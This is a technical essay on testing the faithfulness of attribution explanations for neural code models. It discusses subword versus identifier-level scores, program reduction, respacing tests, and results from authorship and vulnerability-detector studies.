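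An identifier usually covers more text than a subword token, so removing the top five identifiers will normally change the output more than removing the top five tokens. The difference is therefore weak evidence of which explanation is better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) addresses the same problem in models of natural language by comparing token explanations with explanations made of longer spans, altering the same number of tokens in each case.

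A constructed example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives its output a probability of 0.90, and removing each token lowers the probability by a fixed amount, whatever else is missing:

| Leaf | Effect of each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| `is_not_valid` | `is` 0, `_not` 0.30, `_valid` 0.05 | 0.35 |
| `old_user_record_list` | `old` 0.06, `_user` 0.06, `_record` 0.06, `_list` 0.06 | 0.24 |
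| `return` | `return` 0.20 | 0.20 |

A token-level explanation ranks `_not` and `return` first. An explanation that adds up the scores for each leaf ranks the two long names first. The comparison then depends on what we hold equal:

| Removed | Fall with token ranking | Fall with merged ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top two units | 0.50 (2 tokens) | 0.59 (7 tokens) |
| Top seven tokens | 0.79 | 0.59 |

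The merged explanation looks better when we count units and worse when we count tokens. When effects add up, as they do here, merging can't improve the result if we remove the same number of tokens, because removing the highest-scoring tokens causes the largest possible fall. Merging can improve the result only if the fragments' effects depend on one another or the token scores are inaccurate.

Suppose instead that the model can use either fragment of a two-token name. When tokens are removed one at a time, each fragment scores 0, so their sum is also 0. Yet removing both lowers the probability by 0.60. Two brackets elsewhere score 0.10 each. If only two tokens can be removed, ranking by token score selects the brackets, and removing them lowers the probability by only 0.20. Scoring the name as a whole ranks it first, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.60.

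Tokens are a reasonable unit for the limit when both explanations concern the same model. Characters are better when the explanations concern different models, because their tokenizers can split the same name into different numbers of tokens.

Removing the same number of tokens under each ranking can still do different amounts of damage. Seven scattered tokens may damage seven names, while the merged ranking above removes two names completely and leaves the rest intact. A fair test therefore compares the token ranking with random scattered tokens, and the merged ranking with random whole names of similar length. It should also include random groups of neighbouring tokens. If those groups do as well as identifiers, any benefit comes from grouping and not from the syntax tree.

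### Arguments for merging

Subword fragments are often poor features to test. Removing `n` from `add_numbers`, for example, may mainly measure the effect of damaging the name. The whole name is closer to a feature the model could use or ignore.

Merging can also reduce random error relative to the size of the score. Methods such as sampled Shapley values have this error because they estimate each score from a limited number of runs. Suppose four fragments each have a true score of 0.05 and an independent error of about 0.05. Their sum has a true value of 0.20 and an error of about 0.05 × √4 = 0.10, so merging cuts the error from about 100% of the score to about 50%.

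This only works if the fragments share the influence. If one fragment has the whole 0.20 and the others have none, its own score is four times its error, and adding the other three raises the error without adding information. Errors in the same direction don't average out either. For example, if every removal breaks the code and makes the model less certain, all four scores will be too high, and so will their sum.

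A third advantage is that a tool working with whole units can choose edits that keep the code valid, such as deleting a statement or renaming a variable everywhere. Removing a subword token usually leaves a misspelled name or an unmatched bracket.

### Arguments against merging

As the `is_not_valid` example showed, a merged score can hide a decisive fragment such as `_not`. A test that removes whole names won't detect this loss, because it never removes the fragments separately.

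Merging scores according to the syntax tree may also group tokens into units that the model doesn't use. A model might respond to part of a name, such as the ending `_list`, wherever it occurs. Its units may also be larger than a leaf, as the token-erasure experiments suggested.

Merging also makes scores easier to believe whether or not they are accurate. Sun warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence or hide how a model fails.

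### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means that the scores correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the error we accept, and the change is in the model's output score before softmax. Validity means that training prepared the model for the kind of altered input used in the test.

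Summing token scores can give the wrong score for a whole identifier even when every token score is correct. Suppose a tool replaces the four tokens of `add_numbers` one at a time, and the output falls by 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Each score is exact for its own token, and their sum predicts a fall of 1.4 for the whole name. If replacing the whole name lowers the output by only 0.8, the merged score is wrong by 0.6. Repeating this check for many identifiers would show how far a tool's merged scores can be trusted, and needs only one extra model run per name.

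Agreement also depends on the type of score. The sum of integrated gradients for a name is in the same units as the output, so we can compare it with an observed change in the output. Attention mass is not in those units, so we can only test whether names with more of it cause larger changes.

Validity is the harder condition to meet with code. Ordinary code models are trained mostly on complete programs, which rarely contain `add_umbers` or a header with a missing parameter. When the output changes after such a deletion, the unusual input may cause part of the change. This problem affects both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it is worse for sufficiency because the few tokens it keeps seldom look like a program.

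Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, give an example. They asked Code2Vec, an older model that predicts a method's name from its code, to name an Android method called `onCreate`. They then repeatedly cut characters from the code for as long as the prediction stayed correct. At one stage, the probability of the correct name had fallen to 0.46:

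```
id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }
```

Nine steps later, with more characters gone, it was 0.86:

```
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }
```

The steps between these versions turned `Bu` into `u`, `save` into `ve` and `snte` into `e`. An explainer that measured these deletions would treat the deleted letters as evidence against `onCreate`. More likely, the model's prediction changed because one set of meaningless names replaced another.

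Code that parses isn't necessarily valid in Madsen and colleagues' sense. The parser that Code2Vec depends on accepted both versions above, but no programmer would write either. Renaming a variable consistently comes closer to being valid because it produces an ordinary program, but it tests only the choice of name.

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Guide Labs, recommend training the model with missing input from the start. Their paper presents the company's model Steerling-8B, which was trained to fill in randomly masked text, so masked tokens at test time resemble its training input. In the basic version of this training, every token in an example has the same probability t of being hidden. If all values of t are equally common across examples, a four-token name is completely hidden in a fifth of them, usually along with much of the surrounding text. Masking an identifier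 is therefore a far more reasonable test for Steerling-8B than for an ordinary left-to-right model. CodeQ's fine-tuning with randomly removed tokens has a similar purpose, but it changes the model after its original training.

Madsen and colleagues also criticise gradient methods for measuring the effect of tiny changes when people want to know about large ones. This criticism applies more to plain gradients than to integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the full change in the model's output from the baseline. Integrated gradients have a validity problem instead, because the path from the baseline to the real input passes through blends of the two that don't correspond to any actual text.

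### The check in the authorship study

Dipongkor and colleagues tested integrated gradients in their study of models that identify a program's author. They removed the tokens with the highest scores, then kept only those tokens, and calculated two measures over m test programs:

necessity = exp( (1/m) Σᵢ [log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ without top tokens)] )

sufficiency = exp( −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | top tokens of xᵢ) )

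Necessity is the geometric mean of the factor by which the probability falls. It is 10 if the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.09 in every program, and 1 if the probability doesn't change. Their sufficiency measure has a best value of 1, reached when the model gives the author a probability of 1 from the top tokens alone. Unlike the version defined earlier, it doesn't compare this probability with the one for the full program.

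Dipongkor and colleagues report that necessity stayed high for most of their seven models as they removed up to 30% of the tokens, while sufficiency fell steadily as they kept up to 30%. They conclude that integrated gradients found the features that mattered, and use the top 30% in the rest of their analysis.

The trends alone don't establish this. Even when tokens are chosen at random, removing more of a program usually makes its author harder to identify, and keeping more makes the author easier to identify. The useful comparison is between the top-scoring 30% of tokens and a random 30%. The result also covers only individual tokens, so it can't show that merged scores for names or categories would pass the same test.

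The top 30% of features in programs by the same author overlapped by 84% to 94%. This shows consistency, but tokens such as `int` and `(` appear in most C++ programs and could produce much of the overlap whoever the author was.

Later in the study, they averaged the token scores over 14 syntax categories and related the results to how easily each model could be fooled. They used GPT-4 to rewrite programs without changing their behavior, then checked whether the models still named the right author. Scores for the four smallest models were spread fairly evenly over the categories, and the rewrites fooled these models 16% to 18% of the time. Scores for the three larger models were concentrated in a few categories, and these models were fooled 25% to 57% of the time. Their explanation is that a model with evenly spread scores can still rely on the categories that a rewrite leaves unchanged.

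This comes close to an agreement test for merged scores, because it uses them to predict the effect of an edit. But the median rewrite changed 11 of the 14 categories. The models also differ in size and training, and Code Llama, which was fooled most often, was only partly fine-tuned. A stronger test would use one model and check whether rewriting its high-scoring categories changes more predictions than rewriting its low-scoring ones.

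### Cutting programs down to what the model needs

Program reduction removes as much code as possible without changing the model's prediction. The 2021 study by Rabin and colleagues adapts delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink an input that makes software crash:

1. Divide the program into parts.
2. Test each part alone, and test the program with each part removed.
3. If the model still makes the same prediction, continue with the smaller version.
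4. Otherwise, divide the program into finer parts and try again.
5. Stop when removing any single part would change the prediction.

The final program is a kind of sufficiency result, since the remaining code is enough for the model to give the same answer. On average, the method removed 61% to 62% of the removable tokens for two models that predict method names, and 89% to 94% for two models that find misused variables. The study counts grammar tokens, so `onCreate` is one token no matter how a modern tokenizer would split it.

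Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, compared this token-by-token procedure with one that removes whole subtrees of the syntax tree and tries only programs that the grammar allows. Only about 10% of the token-by-token candidates were valid programs. The tree-based version removed about 20% more tokens on average and took about eight minutes for a large method instead of 17.

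A smaller result doesn't prove that the explanation is more faithful. It may just mean that the tree-based search got stuck less often. The study's renaming test is more informative. The researchers listed the "key" tokens that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for a given method name. They then went back to the original programs, renamed one variable at a time to `var` throughout, and counted how often the prediction changed:

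| Model and method | Share of variables listed as key | Predictions changed, key variables | Predictions changed, all variables | Share of all changes found among key variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec, token by token | 63% | 15% | 12% | 79% |
| Code2Vec, syntax tree | 35% | 18% | 11% | 60% |
| Code2Seq, token by token | 63% | 19% | 13% | 94% |
| Code2Seq, syntax tree | 32% | 38% | 14% | 86% |

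The first and last columns of percentages are calculated from the counts that Rabin and colleagues report. The syntax tree gave a clear improvement for Code2Seq, a model related to Code2Vec. It singled out about a third of the variables, and these included 86% of the variables whose renaming changed the prediction. For Code2Vec, the shorter list was only slightly more accurate and missed 40% of the influential variables.

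This is the best evidence here that respecting syntax can improve an explanation, because the renamed programs are valid code and the test measures a real change in output. It doesn't settle whether to merge subword scores, because both methods began with whole grammar tokens. Both models also build their input from a syntax tree, so they may suit tree-based edits better than a current language model would. The lists describe typical programs with a certain name rather than explain a single prediction.

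The choice of unit can change which part of a program an explanation identifies. In the 2021 study, Code2Vec predicted the name `main` for a Java method. Reducing the method by syntax nodes left `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests the signature mattered, while reducing it by characters left a call to something named `Main` in the body. Each reduced program was enough for the same prediction, so we can't tell from sufficiency alone which feature the model relied on when it had the full program. Presenting only the tree-based result would hide the fact that the model could also predict `main` from the character-based one.

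### Tests on vulnerability detectors

Vulnerability detectors provide a further check, because researchers can often say which lines contain the security flaw. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, reduced vulnerable programs in the same general way, but gave the detectors only versions that would compile. One of their examples is this C code:

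```
int a = 99;
int b = 57;
char arr[69];
if (b < a) {
    b = 78;
}
arr[b] = 'X';
```

The last line writes past the end of the array. Shortening the condition to `if (b)` doesn't fix the flaw, but a detector with near-perfect test scores then classified the code as safe. An explanation that gave `< a` a high score would look wrong to a programmer, but it would accurately describe what the detector depended on.

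Suneja and colleagues tested three kinds of neural network on three datasets. They reduced each program that a detector had correctly flagged, then used Infer, a program analysis tool, to check whether the flaw was still there. Recall, the share of vulnerable programs that a detector flags, fell from the high 90s to around 60% when they counted only cases where the reduced program kept the original flaw. The other reductions show that the detector could flag a program without the flaw, but not that it had ignored the flaw in the full program.

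In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) evaluated ten explanation methods for vulnerability detectors that process code as sequences or graphs. They measured how faithful each explanation was to the detector and, separately, how well it covered the lines containing the vulnerability. All ten methods were poor at identifying those lines.

When explanations miss the vulnerable lines, the detectors may be responsible rather than the explainers. If a detector relies on something unrelated to the flaw, as the reduction results suggest, a faithful explanation should miss those lines. Merging token scores into lines or statements could raise line coverage by enlarging the highlighted area, without making the explanation more faithful to the model. Overlap with the real flaw shows whether an explanation helps someone find a bug, not whether it is faithful.

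### Does the score survive a change of spacing?

The mismatch between tokens and leaves suggests another test. A space after the dot in `.factorial`, for example, changes the name's tokens but not the program or its leaves. If an identifier's score describes how the model uses the name, it should stay roughly the same as long as the model behaves in the same way. The test has five steps:

1. Record the model's output, its probability and the score of each identifier.
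2. Add spaces that change the tokens, and check that the parser still finds the same leaves.
3. Run the model again to see whether its preferred output or the probability of the original output has changed.
4. Recompute the identifier scores for the original output and compare them with the first set.
5. Repeat the process with spaces that change other tokens but leave those in the names alone.

The spacing rules in TokDrift (Li et al.) would work for both kinds of edit. Adding a space between an opening bracket and an identifier can change the identifier's tokens, while adding one between `)` and `:` normally doesn't. The second edit is needed as a control because unusual spacing can affect the model even when every identifier keeps its tokens.

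The formula used to merge token scores can affect the result. Suppose `.factor` scores 0.7 and `ial` scores 0.1 before the change, and `␣factorial` scores 0.55 afterwards. If `.factor` is assigned to the name, the name's summed score falls from 0.8 to 0.55, but its mean score rises from 0.4 to 0.55. From the same token scores, a tool that sums would report that the name had become less important, and a tool that averages would report that it had become more important.

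A changed score isn't automatically an error, so the scores and the output have to be read together:

| Output | Identifier scores | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The explanation is stable for this edit |
| Same | Different | The explainer or merging formula is unstable, or the model reached the same output differently |
| Different | Different | The explanation may be following a real change in the model |
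| Different | Same | The explanation missed the change, or the new spaces caused it |

When the output stays the same but the scores differ, the researcher can look for the cause by replacing the whole name in both versions and measuring the effect on the output. If the effect is about the same in both, the model's use of the name probably hasn't changed, and the difference in scores comes from the explainer. If the effect differs along with the score, the explanation may be right. For methods that use random sampling, the researcher should also run the explainer several times on the original code, because some of the difference may be sampling error.

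Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explainer that always gave the function's name the highest score would pass this test on every program. *Towards Transparent AI* includes the consistency of explanations under small input changes among its measures of faithfulness. Testing consistency can catch some unfaithful explanations but can't confirm that one is faithful, so the removal or renaming tests are still necessary.

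In TokDrift, Li and colleagues ran the output half of this test and found that respacing changed whether some answers were correct. They compared answers and hidden states, not attribution scores. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test with an explainer, so whether identifier scores stay stable under respacing remains an open question.
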